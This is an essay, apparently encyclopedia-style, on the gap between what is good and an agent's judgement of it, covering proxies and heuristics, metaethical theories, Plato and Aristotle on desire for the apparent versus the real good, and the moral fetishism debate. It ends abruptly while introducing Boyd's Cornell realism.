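# The Difference Between the Good and an Agent's Judgement of It

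## The good itself, judgements of it and shortcuts to it

Ethics is the branch of philosophy concerned with what is good and how people should live. It needs a distinction between what is good and what somebody thinks is good, because people disagree about the good, change their minds about it, and at least sometimes seem to be mistaken. If the two are separate, a person's judgement can improve while the good stays the same. Whether they are separate is a question for metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. Philosophers have argued since ancient Greece about which things are good, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), they have looked closely at what it means for something to be good in its own right only in the last hundred years or so.

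### A parent and three kinds of error

A parent wants her son to live well. She cannot measure this directly, as she can his height, so she judges how he is doing, mostly by how content he seems. This takes attention that she does not always have, so on an ordinary working day she goes by his school marks. If they have not dropped, she assumes that he is all right.

Philosophers use "the good itself" to mean what is in fact good, as distinct from what anyone takes to be good. In this example, the good itself is the son's living well, which is what the parent is aiming for. Her judgement of the good is her present estimate of it, which she may reach by feeling or by reasoning. The marks, and her habit of going by them, are a shortcut.

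The boy's life, her judgement of it and his marks can each change without the others. Suppose his closest friend moves away in March. He is lonely, but he hides it at dinner and keeps up with his homework. His life has become worse, while her judgement and his marks are the same as in February. Or suppose nothing in his life changes, but a teacher tells her that the cheerful boy she sees at home eats lunch alone every day. Only her judgement changes. Or the school starts to mark more generously, and his average goes from a B to an A. If she knows about the new marking scheme, she will rightly think no better of how he is doing.

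"The good" in this story could mean how well the boy's life is going, which varies from week to week, or it could mean the standard for what counts as living well. The standard need not have changed when his life got worse in March. Philosophers who speak of a fixed good mean the standard, and they disagree about what, if anything, could keep it fixed.

The parent may have a wrong view of that standard. Suppose she thinks that living well is simply being content. If there is more to a good life than contentment, she could read her son's moods perfectly and still miss how his life was going. Philosophers have long disputed whether there is more. Hedonists, among them Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, hold that pleasure is the only thing good for its own sake and pain the only thing bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore found this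 absurd, because it implies that a world with nothing in it but pleasure is better than one that also has knowledge, love and beauty but slightly less pleasure. William Frankena, a later American philosopher, drew up a long list of candidates for what is good for its own sake, including health, knowledge, friendship, freedom, adventure and novelty. If the hedonists are right, the mistaken parent is the one who counts friends and books as good beyond the pleasure they bring.

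She may instead have the right view of living well but misread the boy, perhaps because she takes his quietness for contentment. Or she may have the right view but be misled by her shortcut. She would have seen that he was unhappy if she had sat down with him for an evening, but she didn't because his marks were good.

Each of these mistakes would be corrected differently. A long talk with her son may be enough to fix a misreading. She could find out that the marks mislead by comparing them over a year with what she learns about him in other ways. It is much less clear what evidence would show her that her whole idea of living well was wrong, since she needs some such idea to tell which facts about him matter. She may also never notice that her idea is wrong, because a wrong idea can still lead to correct judgements. A parent who thinks that living well means winning prizes can conclude,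 correctly, that her happy and prize-winning son is doing fine.

### Procedures and the features they track

A heuristic is a simple procedure for choosing or judging that people use because the full question is too hard to answer each time. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as efficient cognitive processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information. On the classical view, heuristics lead to greater errors than decisions that follow logic or a statistical model. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier reply that the assumptions behind such models often fail to hold, so only evidence can show how well a given heuristic works in an uncertain world. Calling the parent's habit a heuristic is therefore not in itself a criticism.

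A proxy is a feature that someone tracks in place of a value because it is easier to see and usually accompanies the value. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* describes proxies as generally people's best attempt to capture an abstract goal under practical limits. School tests, for example, can include only a limited number of questions.

Heuristics and proxies are easy to confuse because most heuristics use some proxy. *Simple heuristics* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) describes a decision tree for sorting incoming heart attack patients into high and low risk. The doctor asks at most three yes-or-no questions, including whether the patient is older than 62.5 and whether the patient has sinus tachycardia, a heartbeat that is regular but too fast. The doctor may be able to stop after one answer. Nobody weighs the answers and adds them up, and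 it makes no difference whether the patient is 63 or 90. The tree is a heuristic because it is a procedure the doctor follows. The patient's age is a proxy, a feature of the patient that the doctor uses as a sign of a danger that is harder to see.

In the parent's case, the marks are the proxy, and the heuristic is the rule "if the marks hold up, assume he is all right". She could keep the proxy and change the rule, for instance by comparing his marks with last year's instead of his classmates'. She could also keep the form of the rule and change the proxy to how often friends ring the doorbell. Either the proxy or the rule can be at fault. Marks may be a poor sign of how a child is doing, or they may be a decent sign that she handles badly because she panics over a single failed test.

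She also uses his contentment as evidence, and whether it is a proxy depends on what living well is. If contentment is part of a good life, she is attending to part of what she is trying to judge, though she sees only how content he seems. If it merely tends to accompany a good life, it is a proxy like the marks, only a closer one. So nobody can say for certain which features are proxies without taking some view of what is worth having for itself.

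### Wanted for itself, or for what it brings

If asked why good marks matter, the parent may answer that they will get her son into a good university. If asked what is good about that, she may mention interesting work, and then the satisfaction he would take in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar chain. It is good to help people in need because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and this is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. If somebody then asks what is good about pleasure, the natural answer is "It just is." The argument is that if one thing gets its goodness from another, and that from a third, the chain must end in something whose goodness does not come from anything further.

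Whatever is at the end of the chain has final value, which *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) explains as being valuable "as an end" or "for its own sake". The earlier links have instrumental value, which means they are good for what they bring. A thing can have both kinds of value. For example, being healthy may be good in itself and also let the boy play football.

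Many writers use "intrinsic value" for final value, and often this does no harm. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that this usage conflates the contrast between ends and means with the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. In Moore's usage, a thing's value is intrinsic if it depends only on what the thing is like internally. The parent may treasure a drawing her son made when he was four for its own sake, wanting nothing further from it. Yet she treasures it because he made it, which is a fact about its history and not about the paper and crayon. If she is right to value it this way, the drawing has final value that is not intrinsic in Moore's sense.

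Proxies also differ from instruments, though the same thing is often both. An instrument helps to bring about the good, while a proxy is a sign of it. The boy's marks are an instrument because they help him get into university, and a proxy because his mother judges his well-being by them. If he cheated in the exam, the marks would still help him get in, but she could no longer learn much from them about how he was doing.

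The phrase "live well" calls for one more distinction. The parent is thinking about what is good for her son, meaning what is in his interest, and something can be good for a person without being morally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, a villain in excellent health. His health is good for him, but one might well deny that it is a good thing that he has it. People's judgement can differ from what is actually good in both senses. Philosophers have worked out the views in the next few paragraphs mainly for moral claims, but there are closely related views about what is good for someone.

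### "I was wrong about what is good"

Suppose the parent used to think obedience was the best thing in a child and raised her son accordingly. Years later she says, "I was wrong about what is good." She means that her standard was wrong, not that she misread her son or relied too much on his marks. Nearly any philosopher can explain mistakes of those two kinds, but philosophers disagree about what it could mean for a standard to be wrong.

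Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives a thinner definition, on which moral claims purport to report facts and some of them are true. Only some realist accounts add independence.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this independence with a diamond. The diamond is carbon even if everybody believes otherwise, but its value of $1000 depends on people, because it would be worth more if they all thought it was. For a realist, facts about what is good are like the fact that the diamond is carbon. On this view, the parent is reporting an ordinary mistake, and it was already a mistake when she and everyone she knew felt sure. She might never have found this out, since everyone can be wrong about facts that do not depend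 on people.

Expressivists hold that moral sentences are conventional devices for expressing pro and con attitudes rather than beliefs (van Roojen, *Expressivism*, 2015), and that they do not describe moral facts. A. J. Ayer, who held an early version of this view, thought that saying "Stealing money is wrong" is rather like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. This seems to leave the parent nothing to have been wrong about, because dropping an attitude is not the same as correcting an error. Many expressivists now call themselves quasi-realists. They try to make sense of everyday moral talk, including talk of mistakes, without bringing in moral facts. Their usual account of "I might be mistaken", which *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015) credits to Simon Blackburn, is that the speaker worries that some improving change would lead her to give up her view. Applied to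 a past mistake, this would mean that the parent has given up her old attitude to obedience and regards the change in herself as an improvement. Philosophers dispute whether this account works for a person's most basic values.

Constructivists accept that there are truths about what is good or right, but think these truths depend in some way on the people who do the valuing or reasoning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, they differ from realists in holding that facts about what people believe, desire or choose, rather than a prior and independent reality, determine whether a judgement is correct. A person can still be wrong about what is good. In many versions, the correct judgement depends on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*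 (2011), the view appeals partly because it could make such truths independent of people's actual judgements.

How much room this leaves for error depends on the version. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, describes Sharon Street's version, in which a person can go wrong in two ways. First, she may have her ordinary facts wrong. Street imagines a simple creature that values only survival and comes upon a plant it doesn't know is poisonous. The creature still has a reason not to eat the plant. In the same way, the parent may have prized obedience because she falsely believed that obedient children grow up confident. Second, one of her values may not survive scrutiny from the standpoint of the others. Her regard for obedience, for example, may not fit with her wish for her son to think for himself. Greif doubts that the theory can identify errors of this second kind.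 In either case, Street allows no standard outside the parent's own outlook. Kantian constructivists such as Korsgaard go further and argue that proper reflection leads every rational agent to the same moral principles, so the parent could be wrong by a standard that binds everybody.

Relativists hold that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. This view also leaves more room for mistakes than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) explains that a relativist can say that what is true for a society is whatever the fundamental standards of its moral code would actually warrant, which people may not have worked out. Perhaps the code in the parent's town rests on the welfare of children, and she and her neighbours were all wrong to think it called for obedience. The case is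 harder for a relativist if she rejects the fundamental standards themselves, as a dissident does. She is mistaken by those standards, and the relativist owes some account of why they should have authority over her.

These labels overlap. Greif argues that Street's constructivism is a form of relativism about individuals. A relativist can also be a realist. Someone might think, for example, that different castes have different duties and that this is an objective fact. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to be true but never are. They would agree with the parent that she was wrong about obedience, but would say that whatever moral view she has replaced it with is wrong too.

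### Moral progress

Moral progress is change for the better in moral beliefs, conduct or institutions. A parent who gives up a mistaken ideal of obedience would be a small example. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) includes another, a father who learns to be more patient with his children. "For the better" implies a standard of comparison, and realists, expressivists, constructivists and relativists disagree about where that standard comes from.

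Philosophers also disagree about how much the term "moral progress" should cover. On what Sauer and colleagues call the broad conception, any morally desirable change counts. Narrow conceptions exclude some desirable changes. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, for example, count only improvements that result from people exercising their moral powers, such as moral reasoning and motivation, or from improvements in those powers. If a tyrant dies of cancer, the country may be far better off, but on their view it has not made moral progress.

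## Wanting what is good and wanting what seems good

A parent who wants what is best for her son may raise him to be obedient because she thinks obedience is best for him. She then wants two things, what is best for him and his obedience, but she has no occasion to notice the difference while she thinks they are the same. If obedience is in fact bad for him, she gets his obedience but not what is best for him, and it is not obvious which to call her real aim. Philosophers have argued about this since Plato, whose main example was a tyrant.

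### The tyrant in the *Gorgias*

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues with Polus, a young admirer of public speaking. Polus thinks that orators are the most powerful people in their cities because, like tyrants, they can have anyone they please killed, banished or stripped of his property. He is appalled when Socrates replies that orators and tyrants have the least power of anyone, because they do whatever they think best but practically nothing that they want.

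Brown and Shaw, in *Socrates and Coherent Desire*, trace the quarrel to four inconsistent beliefs that Polus holds. He thinks that power is being able to do what you want, that doing what you want is the same as doing what you think best, that people without understanding harm themselves when they do what they think best, and that power is good for whoever has it. The first three beliefs imply that power is bad for people without understanding, which contradicts the fourth. Socrates resolves the contradiction by rejecting the second belief.

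Socrates' argument starts with a patient who takes a painful medicine on doctor's orders. The patient wants to be healthy, not to swallow the medicine and suffer. Similarly, a merchant puts up with the dangers of a sea voyage because he wants the money. Polus agrees that whenever people do one thing for the sake of another, they want the second thing, not the first. Socrates then sorts everything into good, bad and in between. Wisdom, health and wealth are good, and their opposites are bad. Sitting, walking and sailing are in between, because they sometimes do good and sometimes harm. People do them for the sake of something good.

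Socrates treats killing, banishing and confiscating like sailing, as things people do for the sake of something else. A ruler does them because he thinks they will make him better off, so he wants to do them only if they benefit him. Suppose a tyrant has a rival killed, thinking this good for himself when it is really bad for him. He has done what he saw fit but not what he wanted, because he wanted a benefit and the killing brought none. Polus accepts this reluctantly, and Socrates twice has to ask him why he does not answer.

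"Good" here means good for the tyrant, so the conclusion holds only if murder harms the murderer, which nothing so far shows. Polus is sure that it need not, and he cites Archelaus, the ruler of Macedonia. Archelaus got his uncle and cousin drunk and murdered them, then drowned the rightful heir, a boy of about seven, in a well. Polus thinks Archelaus is plainly happy. Socrates needs a separate argument, later in the dialogue, to show that injustice is the worst thing that can happen to the unjust person himself.

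Polus concedes part of the point. Socrates imagines standing in a crowded market with a dagger under his arm, able to kill anyone he sees fit to. Polus denies that this would be great power, because the city would punish the killer. So even he does not think doing as you see fit is worth much when it leaves you worse off.

The doubtful step is from "he wants to kill if it benefits him" to "if it does not benefit him, he does not want to kill". Barney, in *Plato on the Desire for the Good*, points out that Archelaus might agree to this and mean only that he loses interest in a killing once he *thinks* it will do him no good. Socrates takes it to mean that if the killing will *in fact* do him no good, he does not want it now, whatever he thinks. Brown and Shaw also see Socrates moving from what seems good to the agent to what is good in fact, but they think he can defend the move. They compare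 it with his habit of telling Polus that Polus believes something he has just denied, because it follows from his deeper beliefs. On their reading, wanting is what they call reflective desire, and a person can be as wrong about what he wants in this sense as about his deeper beliefs.

### Nobody desires bad things

In the *Meno*, Meno proposes that virtue is desiring fine things and being able to get them. Socrates argues that nobody desires bad things. He thinks the part about desire adds nothing to the definition, since everybody desires good things, including the wicked.

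Barney presents the argument as a process of elimination. Meno believes that some people desire bad things because they mistake them for good ones, and that others desire bad things knowing they are bad. Socrates asks whether the people who know expect the bad thing to benefit them. If they do, they don't really know that it is bad, because to think something beneficial is to think it good, so they belong with the people who are mistaken. If they expect it to harm them, they must also expect it to make them miserable, and nobody wants to be miserable. Only the people who are mistaken remain, and Socrates says that they desire good things, because they believe those things are good.

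Both halves of this can be challenged. A smoker may know that cigarettes will make him ill and want one anyway, even though he doesn't want the illness. Barney answers that Plato is making a more modest claim than it seems, namely that people want a thing only if they see some value in it. The smoker fits this claim because he finds the cigarette pleasant.

Socrates' treatment of mistaken people is harder to defend. Oedipus wants to marry Queen Jocasta, not knowing that she is his mother. He would be horrified to hear that he wants to marry his mother, yet on some occasions it would be correct and informative to say so. Gerasimos Santas, in a discussion that Barney takes up, gives a more everyday example, in which a diner who wants pepper reaches for the salt by mistake. Santas calls the pepper the intended object of the diner's action and the salt the actual object. Socrates describes people's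 desires by the intended object alone, and in the *Meno* he gives no reason for doing so.

### The apparent good and the real good

Barney finds two theses in these passages. The first, which she calls the Appearance thesis, is that all desire is for the apparent good, which is whatever the person takes to be good. The second, the Reality thesis, is that people can desire only what is in fact good.

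The two theses give opposite answers about the tyrant, although they can look like a single claim. They look alike because someone who pursues what seems good to him wants it to be good, just as someone who asks for an apple wants a real apple without needing to say "real". Suppose Archelaus says that he desires to be the most powerful man in Macedonia, and suppose Socrates is right that power without wisdom is not a good. The Appearance thesis implies that Archelaus desires power, because he thinks it good, while the Reality thesis implies that he does not, because it isn't good. The Reality thesis then has to explain what made him drown the boy. Calling his motive "seeing fit" instead of "desire" doesn't help much if seeing fit does everything that a desire does.

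Barney keeps the Appearance thesis as it stands and treats the Reality thesis as an explanation of it. Archelaus desires what seems good to him, but he is aiming at what really is good, whether or not he desires it. If power isn't good in this way, his desire is mistaken. In Barney's words, a person who desires is trying "to track what is antecedently valuable". The value comes first, the person forms a belief about it, and the desire follows from that belief.

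Plato thought that Archelaus desires power because he thinks it good. Thomas Hobbes reversed this explanation. He thought that "good" is just the name each man gives to whatever he desires and that nothing is good in itself, so Archelaus calls power good because he desires it. Plato and Hobbes could agree on which things Archelaus desires and calls good, but only on Plato's account can he be mistaken in desiring power.

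Barney finds support in the *Republic*, where Socrates says that many people are content with what merely seems just, but nobody is content with what merely seems good. A reputation for justice brings people safety and their neighbours' esteem, which may be all they want.

Some people do seem to want what is bad as such. Milton's Satan cries "Evil be thou my Good". The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that one could still ask Satan what was good about its being evil, and that he could answer that he keeps his liberty by refusing to submit. Barney would explain other perverse desires similarly, by finding some familiar value, such as freedom or pleasure, that the person sees in the bad thing. But if every desire can be explained this way, "people desire what they think good" may mean no more than "people desire what they desire". Barney replies that the thesis still rules out Hobbes's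 view, because it commits Plato to a view about whether the desire or the belief comes first.

A more serious difficulty is that Socrates says flatly that the tyrant does not do what he wants, and later adds that nobody does injustice willingly. On Barney's reading, Archelaus does, in a legitimate sense, want to kill. She responds by weakening "unwillingly". She takes Plato to mean that Archelaus falls short of a higher kind of freedom, because he wanted something good and the particular desires he formed led him away from it. Plato cannot mean that the murders were like a twitch of the arm, since he holds wrongdoers responsible and expects the gods to punish them after death.

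Barney admits that Archelaus can accept everything she says about desire and still insist that what is really good for him is a pleasant state of mind, which he can hardly be wrong about in the long run. The structure of desire does not settle what the real good is, or what makes it real.

### Penner, Segvic and Wolfsdorf

Terry Penner accepts the Reality thesis without qualification and drops the Appearance thesis. Wolfsdorf (2008), in *Gorgias 466a4–468e5*, quotes his argument from parents who want what is best for their children. Penner thinks only an unusually obtuse parent would suppose that whatever she believes is best for her child very likely is. A parent therefore wants what really is best, even where it differs from what she believes is best. Penner sees no reason why people should not want things for themselves in the same way. He also counts the consequences of an action as part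 of what the action is, which leads to some surprising results. If marrying an heiress would make John happy, and he wants to marry one and falsely believes Mary is an heiress, then on Penner's account he does not want to marry Mary.

Barney objects that this puts a single desire behind everything anyone does, a desire for "the good, whatever it may turn out to be". She grants that people have some desires of this form, as when a visitor wants to eat at the best restaurant in Chinatown without any idea which one it is. But such desires are distinctive because most desires are not like them.

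Heda Segvic compares wanting to perceiving. A man with an image of a tree in his head does not see a tree unless a tree produced the image in the right way. Segvic's Socrates thinks that a person likewise wants something only if he recognises that it is good. On this view, Archelaus does not want his power, and a man who hits on the right thing by coincidence does not want to do it. Barney objects that Plato seems to be stating a law about everything that moves people. Plato switches freely between wanting, desiring, loving, pursuing and hunting, as if the choice of verb made no difference.

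Wolfsdorf doubts that Plato was committed to the premise that everyone desires the good. An ordinary Greek would have accepted it, and Wolfsdorf thinks Socrates uses it to shorten an argument whose conclusion he could also reach without it. If this is right, the *Gorgias* is poor evidence for Plato's theory of desire. It would still show that a man can get what seemed good to him and be no better off.

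### Aristotle and the good person as measure

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle poses a dilemma about wishing, by which he means desire for an end. If people wish for the good, then a man who chooses badly does not wish for the thing he wishes for, since it isn't good. If people wish for the apparent good, then nothing is by nature a thing to wish for. There is only what seems good to each person, and opposite things may seem good to different people.

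Aristotle accepts part of each view. He says that the object of wish is, in truth and without qualification, the good, but that for each person it is the apparent good. For a good person these are the same, while to a bad person anything may seem good. He compares this to the body, where the really healthy foods are those that are healthy for people in good condition, even though other foods may be healthy for the sick. The same is true of what tastes bitter or sweet and what feels hot or heavy.

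Aristotle therefore calls the good person, "as it were, the norm and measure of things". This could mean that things are good because the good person approves of them, or that the good person reliably notices which things are good, as a thermometer measures a room's warmth without heating it. Aristotle's wording favours the second reading, since he says that what most sets good people apart is that they see the truth. The measure is hard to use as practical advice, however, because a person already needs fairly good judgement to tell who the good people are, and Polus, who envies Archelaus, would choose badly.

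Aristotle thinks most people's mistakes come from pleasure. It seems good when it is not, so they choose what is pleasant as if it were good and avoid what is painful as if it were bad. In *Mere Appearances*, Storey attributes to Plato a similar but more pessimistic view, that most of what seems good is not. On this reading, the pleasures of food, drink and sex are the main source of error. They look good even when they do harm, much as a straight stick looks bent in water. They also look larger when they are close, so a pleasure available now seems greater than an equal one next week.

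On Storey's account of the *Protagoras* and the *Gorgias*, a man who eats too much does so because pleasure has distorted his judgement and he believes that the food is worth having, not because his appetite overpowers his judgement. In the *Republic*, Plato divides the soul, so one part of the man can work out that the food is bad for him while another part, which cannot reason, still believes that it is as good as it looks. On both accounts the remedy is to question how things look, which leaves open whether feelings can also teach people what is good.

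### "Whatever is right"

Wanting to eat at the best restaurant in Chinatown, whichever that is, differs from wanting to eat at a particular restaurant that happens to be the best. Philosophers call the first desire *de dicto* (Latin for "about what is said") and the second *de re* ("about the thing"). Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, illustrates the difference with W. V. O. Quine's example "I want a sloop". The speaker may want a particular sloop in the harbour, or she may want a sloop and not mind which.

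Since the 1990s philosophers have argued about the same distinction in moral motivation, though they discuss wanting to do what is right, where Plato discussed wanting what benefits oneself. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, borrows an example from Jamie Dreier about a woman called Kalista, who desires to do what is right. Read *de re*, this means that various things are in fact right, such as keeping a promise or visiting a sick friend, and that Kalista desires to do each of them. Read *de dicto*, it means that she desires to do whatever is right. She could have this *de dicto* desire with no idea of what is right, or with a terrible idea of it. If she thought it right to beat up homeless people, the desire would lead her to do so.

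The debate began with Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith argued against externalism, the view that a person can judge an act to be right and, without being irrational, have no motivation to do it. Externalists think the judgement motivates her only in combination with a separate desire. Smith, an internalist, thinks that anyone who judges an act right has some motivation to do it, unless she is weak-willed or irrational in some other way.

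His example is a person who has always voted for the libertarian party. A friend argues with her until she concludes that it would be right to vote for the social democrats, and she then becomes motivated to do so.

1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation reliably changes too.
2. According to externalists, the new judgement cannot bring this about alone, so they must explain it by some desire that she already had.
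3. Her desires for particular things cannot explain it. She wanted to vote libertarian, and that gives her no push towards the social democrats.
4. Externalists must therefore say that she had a standing desire to do whatever is right, and that she wants to vote for the social democrats only as a way of satisfying it.
5. But good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their families and friends. To care only about doing what one believes right is "a fetish or moral vice".
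6. So externalists have a false picture of good people.

Smith supports the fifth step with a case from Bernard Williams. A man's wife and a stranger are both drowning, and he has time to rescue only one of them. If he thinks "it's my wife" and then thinks that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife, he has had "one thought too many". His wife might reasonably hope that the first thought would be enough. Smith believes that a person who must consult a general desire to do right puts the same kind of distance between herself and the people she is supposed to care about. Carbonell shows what is plausible in this by comparing morality with the rules of the road. If the law changed to require driving on the left, a driver would comply without caring about the left side as such, and nobody would think less of her. But if she hit an animal, people would expect her to care about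 the animal.

### Replies to the charge of fetishism

Much of the argument depends on the word "only" in the fifth step. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, replying to Smith in 1999, pointed out that externalists need not make the desire to do right a good person's only basic moral desire. It can be one among many. In a passage Carbonell quotes, she adds that it can also give rise to others, as when someone takes up a cause because she thinks it right and later comes to care about it for its own sake. Svavarsdóttir would hesitate to call a person a moral ideal if this never happened. But she thinks a real moral fetishist would be quite different, holding everyone to rigid standards, refusing to discuss what the standards rest on, and treating the question "Why be moral?" as an insult.

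Lillehammer disputes the support for the fifth step. The husband in Williams's example has not changed his mind about anything, so we can learn little from the case about someone who has. There are also cases where a desire to do whatever is right seems admirable. A woman at a party is tired of her husband and, for the moment, indifferent to his feelings. She meets somebody charming, judges that an affair would be wrong, and goes home because she wants to do what is right. In another case, a father learns that his son is a murderer who will face execution if the father tells the police. He judges that he ought to tell them, and does. Lillehammer asks why goodness should require this man to have a direct desire to send his son to his death.

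Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, adapts Smith's own example. Her voter, Sean, has become convinced that he ought to vote for the social democrats, though he would be richer under the libertarians. He decides that doing right matters more than the money, and it would be strange to call that a vice.

Smith's second, third and fourth steps are also less secure than they look. Externalists can say that in good people a new moral belief often simply causes a new direct desire. Lillehammer thinks nothing in externalism rules this out. Externalists deny only that people whose new belief doesn't cause such a desire must be irrational. Bosco reports that Dreier prefers to say that the good person wants to want what is right. This second-order desire produces a direct concern for, say, the poor people whom the social democrats would help, and she votes for their sake.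 Smith objects that wanting to have the right wants is just as self-absorbed.

Carbonell argues that good people need both direct concerns and a desire to do what is right, because direct concerns are slow to change and often ought to be. She develops a case of Lillehammer's in which a man comes to believe that morality demands far greater sacrifices than he had thought. In her version, he has built much of his life around painting watercolours. If he could stop caring about painting as soon as he changed his mind, one might wonder how much he had cared before. While he still cares about it, his desire to do what is right can get him to act on his new view. The same desire can stop a driver who has recently decided that it is wrong to drive without sleep but still feels like setting off. Carbonell also does not accept that the extra thought in Williams's case is always one too many. The husband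 should have that thought if he could reach his wife only by steering his boat through twenty swimming children.

Smith's charge is convincing against someone who cares only about rightness. The replies show that externalists need not think good people are like that, so the argument does not refute externalism. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) reports that his views have changed in several ways in thirty years, but he still thinks that moral judgement and motivation have some necessary connection. Philosophers have also applied the charge to the question of which right actions deserve praise. In *What is moral fetishism?*, Lerm (2024) describes how many philosophers have come to hold that an action deserves moral praise when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right, and not because it is right. One could accept this and still think that a good person needs some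 desire to do whatever is right, if only to regulate her direct concerns.

### Expecting to be wrong

Suppose the parent, having been wrong about obedience, expects that some of her present values are mistaken too, though she cannot tell which. Her direct concern for honesty will lead her to tell the truth and raise a truthful son, but it gives her no reason to ask whether honesty deserves so much concern.

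A mother who values obedience could question it because of another direct concern, such as love for her son, if she saw that obedience was making him timid. This works when the value is supposed to serve something else she cares about. Aboodi's *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?* is about moral beliefs that do not rest on others in this way. Sometimes it is appropriate to re-examine even these, and good people tend to do what is appropriate. Aboodi concludes that good people must have, besides their direct concerns, a motivation to follow the moral truth whatever it is.

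If she wants her son to be both truthful and kind, she will sooner or later find that he cannot always be both. This clash between two direct concerns may start her thinking, but it gives her a reason only to settle the matter somehow, and she could do that by dropping whichever value was less convenient. If she wants to settle it correctly, she already has a desire of the kind that Smith distrusts. An internalist could say that she judges it right to inquire and that this judgement moves her directly, but she would still be inquiring to find the right answer, whatever it is. Dreier's proposal also relies on such a desire, since a person who wants to want what is right must mean whatever is right.

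Carbonell gives the example of a voter who has to decide about raising the minimum wage and learns that economists who care about the poor disagree. She has no direct desire to vote either way, but she reads and deliberates because she wants to get it right. Bosco gives a parallel example from outside morality. Haley wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on doctors and dietitians to tell her what that is. Leafy vegetables rich in vitamin K are healthy for most people, but doctors advise patients on the drug warfarin to avoid them. If Haley had to start taking warfarin, she would only need to buy different food, while someone who valued vitamin K for its own sake would have to change what she wanted.

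A desire to do whatever is right is only as safe as the judgement that directs it, as Kalista's case shows. Lillehammer remarks that a person who acted on her moral judgements whatever they were might be guilty of a moral fetishism of her own. If the parent ever concluded that she ought to do something cruel to her son, her love for him would be a good reason to check her reasoning. So direct concerns are useful to her even while she doubts some of them.

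Barney notes that Xenophon, another writer who knew Socrates, describes him as praying simply for good things, because he thought the gods know best what those are. She takes this as Socratic advice about humility, not as a description of how all desire works. The parent could follow the advice without appealing to gods, by wanting whatever is really good for her son and treating her present list as provisional. Her wanting this would not prove that anything is really good for him, just as wanting a sloop would not prove that anyone has ever built one.

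## What could make the good a fixed target

A parent who wants whatever is really good for her son, and treats her current list of what is good for him as provisional, assumes that something other than the list settles what belongs on it. Otherwise she would have nothing to correct it by. Philosophers have proposed several things that could settle it. One is a property in the world that people were talking about long before they understood it. Another is the response of an imaginary judge who knows everything relevant. A more recent proposal is that moral words stand for a question that people are already asking, though none of them could write it out.

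### What "fixed" means

A standard of what is good is fixed if its requirements don't depend on anyone's opinion of them. If the standard is fixed, obedience was worth the same before and after the parent changed her mind about it.

The right act can still vary with the circumstances. A doctor who prescribes paracetamol for a child may allow 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so a 10-kilogram child gets 150 milligrams and a 20-kilogram child gets 300. The rule stays the same even though the dose changes as the child grows. Similarly, the parent may be right to choose her son's clothes when he is three and wrong to choose them when he is fifteen, under a single standard that gives weight to both his comfort and his independence. A standard can be written as a function S that takes circumstances c and returns a verdict S(c). Calling S fixed means that nobody changes it by coming to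 believe something different about it.

The circumstances can include people's attitudes. If the boy loses interest in football, a season ticket stops being a good present for him, because whether a present is good depends partly on what the recipient likes. A fixed standard can allow for that, but it cannot allow the ticket to be a good present simply because his mother has judged it to be one.

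A fixed standard also does not have to hold for every creature. Facts about which foods nourish humans do not depend on anyone's opinion, but they are not true of cows. Standards can also be fixed to different degrees. A standard might not depend on what one person thinks but still depend on the views of her whole society, or it might depend on neither but still depend on what people would think after long reflection.

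### Good because approved, or approved because good

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for murder and is sure that this is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is, and Euthyphro eventually answers that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro says they love it because it is pious. Socrates replies that their love is therefore not what makes it pious, and that Euthyphro has only mentioned something that happens to pious things.

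The same question applies to goodness and to any approver, divine or human. If things are good because the approver approves of them, the approver can never approve of the wrong thing, and what is good changes whenever the approval does. An approver who instead approves of things because they are good can be mistaken without changing what is good. Anyone who takes this second view has to explain what goodness is and how people find out about it. Barney's contrast between Plato and Hobbes was about a version of this question, with desire in place of approval.

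### A property that people can be wrong about

People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew its chemical composition. Aristotle wrongly thought it was an element, but he was still referring to water. *The Rules of "Goodness"* (Bloomfield, 2003) retells the usual explanation, which is that a community intended to refer to a certain physical substance by the word "water", and people later learned that the substance was H2O. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this idea into the causal theory of reference, on which a word refers to whatever its use is causally linked to in the right way, even if no speaker can describe that thing correctly.

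A group of moral realists, often called Cornell realists, think that "good" works similarly. Their theory is partly an answer to Moore's open question argument. Anyone who understands the question "Is pleasure pleasant?" knows that the answer is yes, but someone can understand "Is pleasure good?" and still be unsure. Moore thought this showed that "good" does not mean "pleasant", and that the same test would rule out any other definition in natural terms. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* sets out the further premise he needs, that if moral words have no such definitions, then moral properties are not natural properties. The Cornell realists reject that premise. Water is H2O, even though someone can understand both terms and wonder whether it is.

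Richard Boyd gave the fullest version of the theory. It can be set out in steps.

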